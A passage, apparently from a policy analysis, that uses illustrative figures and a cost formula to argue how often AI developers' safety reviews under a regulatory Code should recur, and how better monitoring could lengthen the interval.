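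Suppose a review costs $900,000, an assumption fails about once every 20 months (λ = 0.05), and each failure does $1 million of harm a month. The best interval between reviews is then √36, or six months. If the harm is four times as large, it falls to three months. These figures are invented, and nobody can reliably price most of the harms, but the formula supports part of the companies' objection. The right interval depends on the risk, so a single deadline for every model will be too short for some and too long for others.

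The formula supports abolishing the deadline only if assumptions never fail unnoticed or the failures do no harm, because otherwise T is finite. But a company could justify a longer interval by improving its monitoring. If it caught half of the failures immediately, λ would fall to 0.025 and the best interval would rise from six months to about eight and a half. Currently, none of the Code's exemptions from the six-monthly update depends on how well a developer monitors the use of its model.
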